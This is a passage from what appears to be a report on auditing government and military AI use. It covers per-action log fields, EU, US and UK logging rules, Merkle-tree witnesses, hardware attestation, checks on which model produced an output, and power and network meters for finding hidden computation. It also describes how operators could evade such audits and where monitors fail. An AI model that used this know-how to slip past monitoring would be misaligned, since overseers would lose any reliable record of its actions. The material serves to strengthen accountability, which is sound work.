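The record of an agent therefore needs two levels. The user, the task and the legal authority usually hold for a whole session, so the software can write them once. Each step then needs its own entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues list eight things to record for each action:

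- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks on it and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the sources the agent had drawn on
- the versions of the software involved
- who delegated the task, if another agent did

The proposed action and the command that ran are separate entries because the software in between may block or alter a proposal. Separate fields also save reviewers time. In tests on invented incidents, searches of these structured records for policy checks or delegations returned only relevant entries. When the same team searched unstructured text, about 1 percent of the results for policy checks and about 8 percent of those for delegations were relevant. Real logs are messier than invented ones, but a reviewer who has to read a hundred entries to find a useful one can review few sessions.

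Existing products fall short of this by varying amounts. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, checked how much of each decision a later reader could reconstruct from sample traces of six widely used sets of agent tools, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores ranged from 42.9 to 85.7 percent, or from three to six of the seven properties on the list. In this small pilot, one researcher scored one demonstration trace per product against his own scheme, so the results do not support ranking the vendors. They do suggest that a customer should check what a product records before relying on the default.

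The gap common to all six was the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this could help a reviewer see which plans an agent considered and dropped. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out on purpose, because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and vendors' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. It is also unclear how far to trust the reasoning. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* grades each field by the evidence behind it, and the agent's stated rationale is the only field that rests on the agent's own account.

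A government customer is well placed to negotiate away the contractual obstacle to keeping the model's reasoning. It would make sense to keep the reasoning where the contract allows, label it as the model's own account, and never accept it as a substitute for the record of tool calls. An agent may write that it checked the no-strike list, but a logged tool call is much better evidence that it did.

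### Translations, contractors' products and disconnected devices

The targeting session was easy in one respect, because everyone knew from the start that it concerned a strike. Suppose a linguist asks a model to translate an intercepted phone call. Nobody reviews the translation closely because the task looks routine. The linguist copies two sentences into an intelligence report, and three weeks later a targeting team in another headquarters uses the report to choose a building. The last field in the linguist's record is still blank because nobody entered the strike in the linguist's system.

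The simplest remedy is to give each output a reference number that stays attached to the text. The report cites the translation's number and the strike file cites the report's, so a reviewer can trace the strike file back to the translation. The record also needs the original recording, because a reviewer cannot tell from the English text alone that the model mistook one word for another.

Reference numbers take less effort and are more reliable, but if they are lost, a reviewer may still be able to trace some of the text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that embeds a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which lets an auditor with the right key identify which agent wrote which passage. In the main tests it attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent's identity, it attributed 22 to 24 percent correctly, compared with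 at most about 4 percent for the methods they compared it with. The customer has to install the method beforehand, and it has little text to work with when only two sentences have been copied.

When a model runs inside a contractor's product, the customer, the integrator and the host each hold part of the record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a trail should remain traceable across organisations even when each has only partial information, because no single organisation controls the whole life of a model. Each organisation could attach the same session number to its part of the record. The contract has to require this in advance and set the same retention period for everyone. If the integrator deletes its part after 30 days and the customer after two years, a reviewer has only 30 days to see the full record.

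Integrators may regard their standing instructions as a trade secret. They could keep the text and give the customer only a version number, as long as they are required to produce the text when a reviewer asks for it. This arrangement fails if the integrator goes out of business, so leaving a sealed copy with the customer would be safer.

A device with no connection, such as a laptop in a command vehicle, may never come back. Before it leaves, staff at the base can record four of the eleven fields in the targeting record: which device it is, who may use it, its mission and orders, and its model, settings and standing instructions. The device then has to store only what happens in the field, and it can delete its copy after handing over that record.

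Even a device that survives may lose its latest entries if its power fails. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much preventing this slows a system down. A system that answered first and saved the record to permanent storage afterwards took a median of 0.14 milliseconds. One that saved the record before answering took 16 milliseconds. That is more than a hundred times slower, but an officer already waiting several seconds for a language model would not notice the added delay. Saving first seems the better default for a device that may come under fire.

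### What the European Union requires

The EU has the most explicit legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category covers certain uses in fields such as policing, migration and public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working.

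Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as by their faces). Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other uses, such as helping officials decide who receives benefits, Article 12 gives the purposes above but no list of fields.

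*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to satisfy the article. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was in charge and whether anyone was really overseeing the system. The paper therefore proposes also recording changes of authority, human oversight, attempts to correct errors, and who was responsible for the final decision. This is a proposed reading of the law, and officials may read it more narrowly.

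Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires customers, which it calls deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 19, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for "providers", usually the vendor or the integrator. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period. Six months is short for reviewing disputed decisions. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim in January and the appeal reaches a court in September, the office may lawfully have deleted the log in July. The customer's duty also covers only logs under its control, so a customer whose cloud service never switched on logging has nothing to keep.

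The strongest rule on legal authority covers police who use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect. Article 26 requires them to obtain authorisation from a court or a similarly binding authority within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect. They must document each use in the police file and show it to regulators on request, although they may withhold sensitive operational data. This rule comes close to the "legal authority" field in the targeting record but covers only one technology.

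None of these logging duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the EU had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Vendors therefore still have no official standard specifying which fields would satisfy Article 12.

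These requirements do not apply when armed forces use AI for military purposes. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. Recital 24, an explanatory passage, justifies the exclusion partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by international law, which already governs defence. International law restricts whom an army may attack, but it has no equivalent of Article 12 that would require the army to keep its prompts.

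The word "exclusively" leaves some cases unclear. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, notes that national security, which is excluded, is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which is ordinary police work. If a police force and an intelligence service share a system for tracking suspected terrorists, the same search might need a log when the police run it but not when the intelligence service does. It would be simpler to log both agencies' searches.

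### What American and British rules require

The main American rules for civilian agencies govern AI systems more than their individual uses. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, directs agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use, assessing its effects and maintaining human oversight. Agencies must also report any waivers from these practices and keep a yearly inventory of use cases, but none of these duties requires them to record what happened in a particular session. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

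OMB's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to set up a way for staff to report language model outputs that violate the government's principles on political neutrality and accuracy. Reporting depends on somebody noticing a bad output. If the agency has not kept the prompt and the model version, the person who handles the report may be unable to tell what caused the output.

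Federal records law can oblige an agency to keep material for years, but it often doesn't require agencies to keep records of their AI use. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which covers prompts, outputs and audit trails, starts from the position that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether one exists depends on what people do with the material, for example whether they rely on it in a decision or circulate it to others. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, noted on 28 August that the guidance offers no "one size fits all" approach. Use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules, according to Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

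Even material that does count as a record may not last long. Agencies can destroy a "transitory" record when they no longer need it, and an "intermediary" record once they have created the record that follows it. Suppose an official uses a model to summarise 200 complaints, edits the summary and puts it in a report. The agency must probably keep the report, but the prompt and the first summary may be intermediary, in which case it can delete them as soon as the report is finished. This is sensible for archiving, because the report documents the decision, but a reviewer would need the deleted material to check whether the model left out the worst complaint.

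The security controls of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies use to protect their computers, come closer to a log of individual events. The section on audit records in its catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, calls for the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identity of those involved. Because the controls were written for computer security in general, an entry could meet the basic requirement without the prompt or the answer. It could record only that a certain officer called the model at 13:52 from a certain workstation and that the call succeeded. Agencies choose which events to log and for how long, so they can add the prompt and the answer if they want to.

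The Defense Department adopted "traceable" as one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under this principle, staff should understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design documents should be auditable. The principle focuses on how the department builds and operates a system, so a well-documented model could satisfy it even if the department kept no record of the ranking of site 5.

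Britain's defence rule on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024), similarly focuses on how teams design, assess and approve dependable systems, and on which senior people are responsible for them. Outside defence, British departments publish descriptions of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which, like the American inventory, has one entry per tool rather than per use. A reviewer can use these rules to learn what a system was for, but needs another source for the record of a session.

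### Storage, secrecy and personal data

All this should be inexpensive to store. Suppose a department has a million interactions a day and each takes up 20 kilobytes, or several pages of text. That is 20 gigabytes a day and about 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. For comparison, GenAI.mil received tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, or fewer than 700,000 a day.

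The figure rises if the log copies every retrieved document. Two hundred intercepted messages of one kilobyte each would add 200 kilobytes to the log of a single session, and drone video would add far more. The log can instead store a reference to each document, as long as the archive keeps the exact version the model received. Backups and security for classified storage cost more than the drive. The total is still likely to be small compared with what a department pays for the models.

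Logging hardly slows the system down. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues added 512 bytes and about 0.05 milliseconds per event. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each tool call against a policy before it runs, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Beshane's slowest method handled about 240 requests a second on one computer. A million requests a day is an average of about 12 a second, so that computer could handle a busy hour with several times the average load.

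The more serious drawback is that the archive is itself a security risk. A foreign spy who stole the targeting log would learn which sites the headquarters was watching, how old its photographs were and how quickly its officers made decisions. This information is more valuable in one place than scattered across a dozen systems. The archive therefore needs at least the same protection as the most sensitive material in it, and fewer people should be able to search it than can use the model.

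The log also holds personal data. A log of intercept summaries contains the private messages of the target's relatives and of people who dialled a wrong number. If the law requires the agency to delete those messages after a year, a log that keeps copies for five years would defeat the purpose of that law. Under the EU act, when an authority refuses to authorise a biometric search, the police must stop using the system and delete the personal data linked to that use. A reviewer would still want to know that the search took place. The police can meet both needs by deleting the face and the name but keeping an entry with the time, the officer and the refusal.

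Encryption can limit what a reviewer sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and learn nothing about the contents of the rest. This works as long as the agency cooperates and hands out individual keys. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

An agency could go further and keep only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text does. If someone later produces a prompt, a reviewer can use the hash to check whether it is the original, but if every copy of the prompt has been deleted, nobody can recover it from the hash. Beshane also warns that hashes do not keep easily guessed data confidential. An intruder who finds the plain hash of a ten-digit phone number can have a computer hash every possible number until one matches.

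| | What a reviewer can do later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retention | Read everything, including sessions that seemed unimportant at the time | An intruder can read everything too, and personal data pile up |
| Tiered retention | Read everything for a set period, then the context of every session and the full text of some | Somebody has to choose which text to keep |
| Hashes only | Check that a text someone else kept is the original | There may be no text left to check |

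Hashes alone are not enough for the clinic case, where the reviewer has to see the photograph and the warning. Full retention may be justified for a few very consequential systems, such as those that rank targets. For most government use, tiered retention looks like the best compromise. If the context fields take up one kilobyte per session, a million sessions a day come to only 365 gigabytes a year, so an agency could afford to keep them for decades unless privacy law requires earlier deletion. It could delete the full prompts, documents and outputs after a year or two, except where an arrest, a strike, a refused benefit or a complaint followed.

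Choosing what to keep is the weak point, because the translation of a phone call looks unimportant until it contributes to a decision to bomb a building. The first retention period should therefore be longer than complaints usually take to surface, which for military operations is probably well over six months. When an investigation begins, every organisation that holds part of the record should immediately stop deleting it. An agency could also keep a random sample of ordinary sessions in full, so that a reviewer can read more than the cases the agency thought important.

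## How to show that the record is complete and unaltered

Suppose the headquarters that bombed site 5 hands a reviewer a log with every field filled in. The reviewer is still relying on the people who have most to lose if the log looks bad. To trust it, the reviewer needs to know that nobody changed the record later, that it was true when the software wrote it, and that nothing is missing. Each of these can hold while the other two fail:

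- **Unaltered, but false and incomplete.** The software writes "model 3.1" while an older version is running, and it never logs the sessions on one laptop. Nobody touches the file afterwards.
- **True when made, but altered and incomplete.** The software correctly records that Major B spent 40 seconds on the decision. A month later somebody changes this to four minutes and deletes the session before it.
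- **Complete, but false and altered.** Every session has an entry, but the clock was wrong all month, and somebody has since replaced the name of an approving officer.

Cryptography deals well with later changes. It can do something about false records, and much less about missing ones.

### Detecting later changes

The simplest protection is a hash chain. The software hashes record 1, joins that hash to record 2 and hashes the two together, then joins the result to record 3, and so on. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every earlier one, so if somebody changes record 2, its hash and every later hash change too.

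But the person who made the change can recalculate all the later hashes, and the new chain will look valid. The chain is therefore useful only if somebody outside the headquarters already holds one of the later hashes. It is also slow to check, because a reviewer has to repeat almost a billion calculations to connect record 2 to the billionth hash.

A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For eight records the tree looks like this, where H3–4 means the hash of H3 and H4 together:

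| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Second level | H1–4, H5–8 |
| First level | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Records | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Suppose a reviewer received the root last month and now wants to check record 3. The headquarters hands over the record and three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The reviewer then does the following:

1. Hash record 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H3–4.
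3. Hash H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4.
4. Hash H1–4 with H5–8, and compare the result with last month's root.

If the two match, record 3 was in the log last month in exactly this form. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different record that gives the same result.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 30 levels can hold about 1.07 billion records, and a reviewer can check any one of them with 30 hashes. These take up less than a kilobyte at the common size of 32 bytes each. A department with a million sessions a day would need almost three years to fill the tree. The reviewer also sees none of the other records, which helps when they have clearance only for the file on site 5.

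The root changes whenever the log grows, so a reviewer needs to know that the new log contains all of the old one. Suppose the log had six records last month and has eight now. The old root was the hash of H1–4 and H5–6. The headquarters supplies H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The reviewer hashes H1–4 with H5–6 and gets the old root, which shows that these hashes describe last month's log. They then hash H5–6 with H7–8, hash H1–4 with the result, and get the new root. Since both roots are built from H1–4 and H5–6, the first six records must be the same in both versions.

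### Why somebody outside has to hold the roots

A dishonest log keeper could maintain two logs, one with the strike on site 5 and one without, and give an inspector general roots from one and a congressional committee roots from the other. Each log would pass every check, so neither body would notice until they compared roots. The log keeper could also restore an old copy of the log and continue from there, leaving out the later records.

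The remedy is a witness, an outside party that receives each signed root, records when it arrived, and shows the same root to everyone who asks. The witness doesn't need to read any records, so it could be a court registry or an allied government. Two rival witnesses would be better than one, because they would be less likely to collude.

Certificate Transparency is a working precedent. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed file stating that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. A company that issued a false certificate could help a criminal impersonate the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers enter certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. Beshane notes that the standard covers Merkle trees, signed roots and the check that a new version of a log extends the old one.

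A military log can't be public, so outsiders can't search it for suspicious entries as a bank can search a public log. Its roots could be public, because nobody can work back from a root to the records. But a signed root normally comes with a count of records, and a sudden jump in the count could warn an enemy of an operation. A cleared witness would avoid this by keeping the counts secret for a few months.

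### A receipt for every request

A root protects only the records that existed when the software calculated it. If the headquarters seals its log at midnight, someone can remove the afternoon's session before then. Receipts help close this gap.

Beshane's study of August 2026, which measured the overhead of saving a record before answering, tested a complete design for receipts. When a request arrives, the software checks it against a policy, gives it the next number in a sequence and writes a record. It then returns a signed receipt that shows a hash of the request, the record's number and whether the record had reached permanent storage. Periodically, the software builds a Merkle tree over the new records and signs the root together with a hash of the previous signed statement. Anyone who kept a receipt can later demand the matching record and a proof that it is in the tree.

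Sealing and checking were fast. On one Apple computer, building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Checking that a record was in the tree took about 4 microseconds, and checking the signature took 26 microseconds. A busy department could therefore seal its log every minute. The bottleneck was numbering the records in strict order while saving each one to permanent storage. Extra parallel workers only queued, raising the typical wait from 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 milliseconds with eight.

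If the software fails to write a record, it stops, because continuing would leave a gap. This protects the audit but could leave a commander without the model in the middle of an operation. A customer could instead let the model continue and mark each output "unlogged" to warn anyone who relies on it.

Beshane had published an earlier version with a more ambitious cryptographic design, but the released software did not reproduce the claimed performance. Beshane claims less for the rebuilt version. It does not check that the user, the model or the time in a record is genuine, and it cannot detect a request that bypassed the software. The test used a simple text-matching policy and no language model.

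Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating it should expose. A receipt therefore shouldn't be treated as proof that a record is true. But it makes it hard to deny later that the record existed, provided someone other than the signer keeps the receipt. If Captain A's workstation stores the receipts and a separate contractor runs the log, the contractor and whoever controls the workstation would have to cooperate to make a session disappear. Receipts add little if the same office runs both the workstation and the log.

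### Was the record true when the software wrote it?

Hardware attestation can show which software wrote a record. Some processors and AI chips have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, that shields a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's administrator. When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code and settings and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A reviewer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

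*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies attestation to the log. The approved program holds a signing key covered by the attestation, so any record signed with that key must have come from the program. If that program also hashes the model file as it loads, the host can't run an older model and log it as version 3.1.

Protected mode can run on recent chips with little loss of speed. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100, which shrank as the chip handled larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200, and its attestation layer added no measurable delay. For Nvidia's B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1 to 3 percent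 with careful configuration, but 30 to 40 percent with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which may want the slowdown to look small. An agency that switches on protected mode without tuning it could easily conclude that it is too slow to use.

The reviewer now has to trust the chip manufacturer's keys, firmware and protection against attackers with physical access. Attestation shows which code ran, but not whether it worked. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, which attestation would not have revealed. In the targeting log, such a package would have written "no warning" every time. Those entries would have been accurate but useless, so the log should also list the rules that were actually active. No chip can verify whether operation order 14 really covered the sites that Captain A typed in.

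### Checking that the answer came from the declared model

A reviewer who doubts the hardware can test a logged answer by repeating the model call that produced it. This is much easier if the log holds the full prompt and the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Running a whole agent again won't reproduce everything it did, because the databases it used have changed.

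*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted copy of the model to check whether a logged answer came from the model the host claims to have used. The reviewer feeds the copy the prompt and the logged answer, and checks at each point whether it would have produced the same next token (a word or part of a word). When the host was honest, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. When the host had secretly used a compressed version of the model, 300 tokens of output were enough to tell the difference almost perfectly. The host does no extra work, and the reviewer can process a finished answer faster than the model generated it.

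The remaining mismatches come from rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. This gives a dishonest host an excuse for small discrepancies. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how to remove that excuse. Two runs on unmodified software agreed to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format and batch size. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of the settings that must match, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the log needs only one extra whole number per step.

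Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts the exact bits several kinds of Nvidia chip will produce, so a reviewer may not need the same hardware. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a small model, and one covered a full pass through it. Nobody has shown that the method works on models as large as the ones governments buy.

These methods require a clean copy of the model. On an air-gapped network, the customer already has a copy, and the vendor could give the reviewer a hash of the original file to check that it matches. The reviewer could then repeat the calculation on a separate machine inside the network, so the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the prompts would not have to leave it.

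If the vendor won't let the reviewer use the model at all, a zero-knowledge proof could help by letting the host prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers. These proofs are still slow. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, an established system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method committed the host to a record of the run in 5.8 milliseconds, but it replaces some cryptographic guarantees with assumptions about how models behave. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time than zkLLM for each parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster chip, but it does not yet hide the model.

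Song's system, from November 2026, took 450 seconds of chip time per proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs alone for a million sessions a day would occupy more than 5,000 chips full-time. The system's default settings are meant to catch a host that swaps the whole model, and they tolerate errors in just under half of the calculation. A reviewer might use such proofs for a few disputed sessions.

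An option that needs less computation is to have several parties check each other's work. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks of computers with different owners, checking took 0.78 percent of the time needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model. But a single customer would probably own all the computers on a closed military network, so there would be no independent parties to make the checks trustworthy.

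| Method | What the reviewer learns | Measured cost | Whom or what the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation in protected mode | Which software ran | 1–8% of throughput if well configured | The chip's manufacturer |
| Repeating the call with the same seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Whether the answer fits the declared model | None for the host | A clean copy of the model |
| Repeating it bit for bit (Cankaya) | The same, with no allowance for rounding | One extra number per step | A clean copy and an accurate log of the set-up |
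| Zero-knowledge proof (Song) | Whether most of the calculation was right, without seeing the model | 450 seconds of chip time for a very small model | The cryptography and the chosen error limits |

For most government deployments, the best choice seems to be to attest every session and repeat a random sample of calls. The two checks fail for different reasons, so a host would find it hard to defeat both.

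### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander rank these protections on a scale from 0 to 3 by who could have tampered with the evidence undetected. Two companion scales cover who controls the auditor and how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that a reviewer can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent's own account | None |
| 1 | An ordinary log that the provider controls | Changes by the agent |
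| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree, with roots held by an outside witness | Also later changes by the operator, host or provider |
| 3 | The same, produced by attested software or with a proof of the calculation | Also records that the provider made up from the start |

A body of evidence gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If the ranking of site 5 has grade 3 but the major's approval is stored in an ordinary database, a finding about the approval has grade 1. A customer that only switches on its cloud service's logging has grade 1 evidence. Grade 2 looks like a realistic minimum for any system whose outputs can lead to an arrest or a strike, because it needs no special chips. Even grade 3 fails if somebody compromises the attestation hardware.

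The grades don't measure completeness. A headquarters could have grade 3 evidence for 900 sessions and nothing for the other 100.

### Finding what is missing

Omission is the hardest problem because a reviewer can't hash a record that does not exist. Records can also go missing without any dishonesty. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log for AI agents that recorded every step when only one program was writing to it. With two programs writing at once, it silently lost 9.66 percent of its records, and with eight it lost 31.32 percent. Making the programs take turns and save each record fully before the next one brought the loss to zero, though each write took about four and a half times as long. A customer should run a test like this before relying on any log.

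If the sequence numbers in a log go from 5,117 to 5,119, a record is missing. Sequence numbers do not reveal sessions that were never numbered, or records missing from the end of the log. To make missing records at the end detectable, the software can send the witness a signed count at fixed times, even when the count is zero. If an expected count does not arrive, that is also a warning.

A reviewer can also compare the log with counts kept elsewhere. The archive that supplies intercepted messages keeps its own record of every search, the login system records who was working, and the host may count tokens for billing. If the archive shows 1,000 searches from the summarising tool and the model's log shows 900 sessions, somebody has to explain the difference. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the people who run the two systems are independent of each other.

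Physical meters are harder to influence, because the reviewer can own them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and trained a monitor to recognize the chip's declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and waiting. The monitor then caught all 188 episodes of hidden model training between these tasks, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

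Training a model and running one load a chip quite differently, but an unlogged summary would draw power in much the same way as a logged one, so a monitor of this kind would probably miss it. Kimpson also found that the monitor can fail without warning if the operator runs forbidden work while the reviewer is recording examples of permitted work. The reviewer should therefore supervise that recording and later test the monitor with work it should catch.

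To look for unlogged prompts, a reviewer can estimate how much work the chip did in total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could not rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity in its declared number format. For Nvidia's A100 the worst-case figure was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. The meter rules out so little because the energy used per calculation varies widely with settings the operator controls. If the reviewer can also repeat the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure falls to 5.9 percent.

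On a machine that can handle a million sessions a day, a 5.9 percent margin is 59,000 sessions. An agency could hide thousands of improper searches for individuals in that margin every day, but it would need about 17 days to summarise the messages of a million Americans at one session each. Power meters might therefore place some limit on mass surveillance, but they can't detect a single hidden session, such as one that led to a strike.

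Network traffic gives finer detail, since every prompt and answer has to cross the network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches tamper-evident taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to sit on every cable into a data centre and hash everything that passes. The reviewer receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The operator must then produce the original data for those hashes, which is checked at a secure facility.

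If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the reviewer checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, a reviewer has a 96 percent chance of detecting an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however large the data centre is. For one false record in a million, the chance is only about 0.3 percent. Random checks can therefore detect habitual cheating but are unlikely to catch a single hidden session. Such a session could be found if each log entry included the hash of its network message, because a computer could then check every message against the log and flag any without an entry.

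Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device as a whole. On a government network, the taps would also have to sit between the model and its users, who are often in the same building.

### Declared scope

Some gaps have good explanations, such as a laptop that has not come back from the field or a disk that failed for four hours. A reviewer can allow for these gaps if the log keeper declares them. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every record a conclusion depends on show whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the log keeper left out and why.

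They illustrate the need with measurements by Certisyn, a company that provides verification services and had applied their scheme to its own records. Certisyn observed 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times and hashed what it received. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. The other eight were compressed files that the same limit had cut short. A hash of a truncated page is valid, and a witness could hold it for years, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

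Comparing file hashes reveals changes that comparing file sizes can miss. Of 298 pages whose hash changed between observations, 294 had the same number of bytes as before.

For the headquarters, a declaration of scope might read: "This log covers all sessions on the planning system from 1 to 31 March. Four hours are missing on 12 March after a disk failure. Two laptops are excluded because they have not returned." A reviewer can check each of these statements, for example by asking where the laptops are. Without a declaration, the reviewer can draw conclusions only about the sessions in the log. The declaration should also state any limit on the length of logged text. If the log keeps only the first 8,000 characters of each prompt, a reviewer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that the model never received the warning on the last page.

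### Getting the evidence off an air-gapped network

An air-gapped network could send the roots to an outside witness over a one-way link, an optical cable with a transmitter inside the network and a receiver outside. Because the link has no equipment for sending anything back, outside attackers can't use it to reach the network.

Security officers will worry more about what goes out, since a link designed for hashes could carry secrets. The design by Cankaya and colleagues partly addresses this. Hashes travel to the reviewer on a dedicated fibre, and a passive splitter gives the operator an identical copy of the light signal, so the operator can recalculate every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. A fixed schedule of one 32-byte root an hour further limits any leak to 768 bytes a day, or a few sentences, even if a corrupt insider controls every bit.

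Alternatively, staff could carry the evidence out. A root can be printed as 64 characters on a sheet of paper, which an officer could read before letting it leave. Staff could also write the whole log, encrypted, to discs that can't be rewritten and deliver them to the witness in bags with tamper-indicating seals, as is done in arms control. If the customer keeps the key, the witness holds a second copy that it can't read. A court or another agreed authority could later order the customer to hand over the key. The customer might claim to have lost it, so a third party should hold a spare.

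Couriers are slower than cables, which gives the customer more time to alter the record. If the discs leave every Friday, the customer can rewrite anything since the previous Friday without contradicting the witness. A device in the field has the same weakness until it returns. Weekly deliveries may be enough for a benefits office, but a system that ranks targets should send its roots at least daily.

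### The copy that nobody logs

All these mechanisms apply only to computers that the reviewer knows about. The customer of an air-gapped deployment holds the model's files and could copy them to another machine with no log, taps or meter. The official machine's log would still be accurate, complete and unaltered. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computers from their design. Attestation can't help either, because a chip can sign a statement about its own software but not about whether other chips exist.

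A vendor could make copying harder by delivering the model encrypted, with a key that only an attested machine running the logging software can obtain. This would protect that vendor's model as long as the hardware remained secure. But the customer could still download one of the many freely available models and use it for any work it didn't want to log.

No reviewer can prove that a government has made no unlogged use of AI, but reviewers can look for signs of it outside the log. Purchase records and electricity bills show how many suitable computers an agency has. The agency's working documents are a more promising source. If every logged output carries a reference number, a reviewer can take a sample of strike files or arrest reports and trace each one back to the log. If a passage reads like a model's summary but has no number, the reviewer has reason to ask who wrote it and on which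 machine.

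## What a reviewer can conclude from the logs

Even a complete and unaltered log does not record whether an action was lawful. It can show that Captain A cited operation order 14, that the model ranked site 5 first, and that Major B approved the strike 40 seconds after opening the ranking. To reach a finding, the reviewer also needs a criterion, and most criteria come from statutes, orders and contracts written without logs in mind. Terms like "lawful", "domestic surveillance" and "appropriate human judgment" refer to legal conclusions or to what someone was thinking. The reviewer has to choose something observable that usually accompanies each one, and know when it is misleading.

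Some rules are easy to check. For example, if only an officer of major's rank or above may approve a strike, a computer can check the rank field in every session. Rules are harder to check when a person has to read the session.

### Lawfulness and surveillance

The most useful sign that a session was lawful is an order or warrant that was in force at the time and covered the people and the purpose involved. To check this, someone has to read a sample of prompts alongside the orders and warrants.

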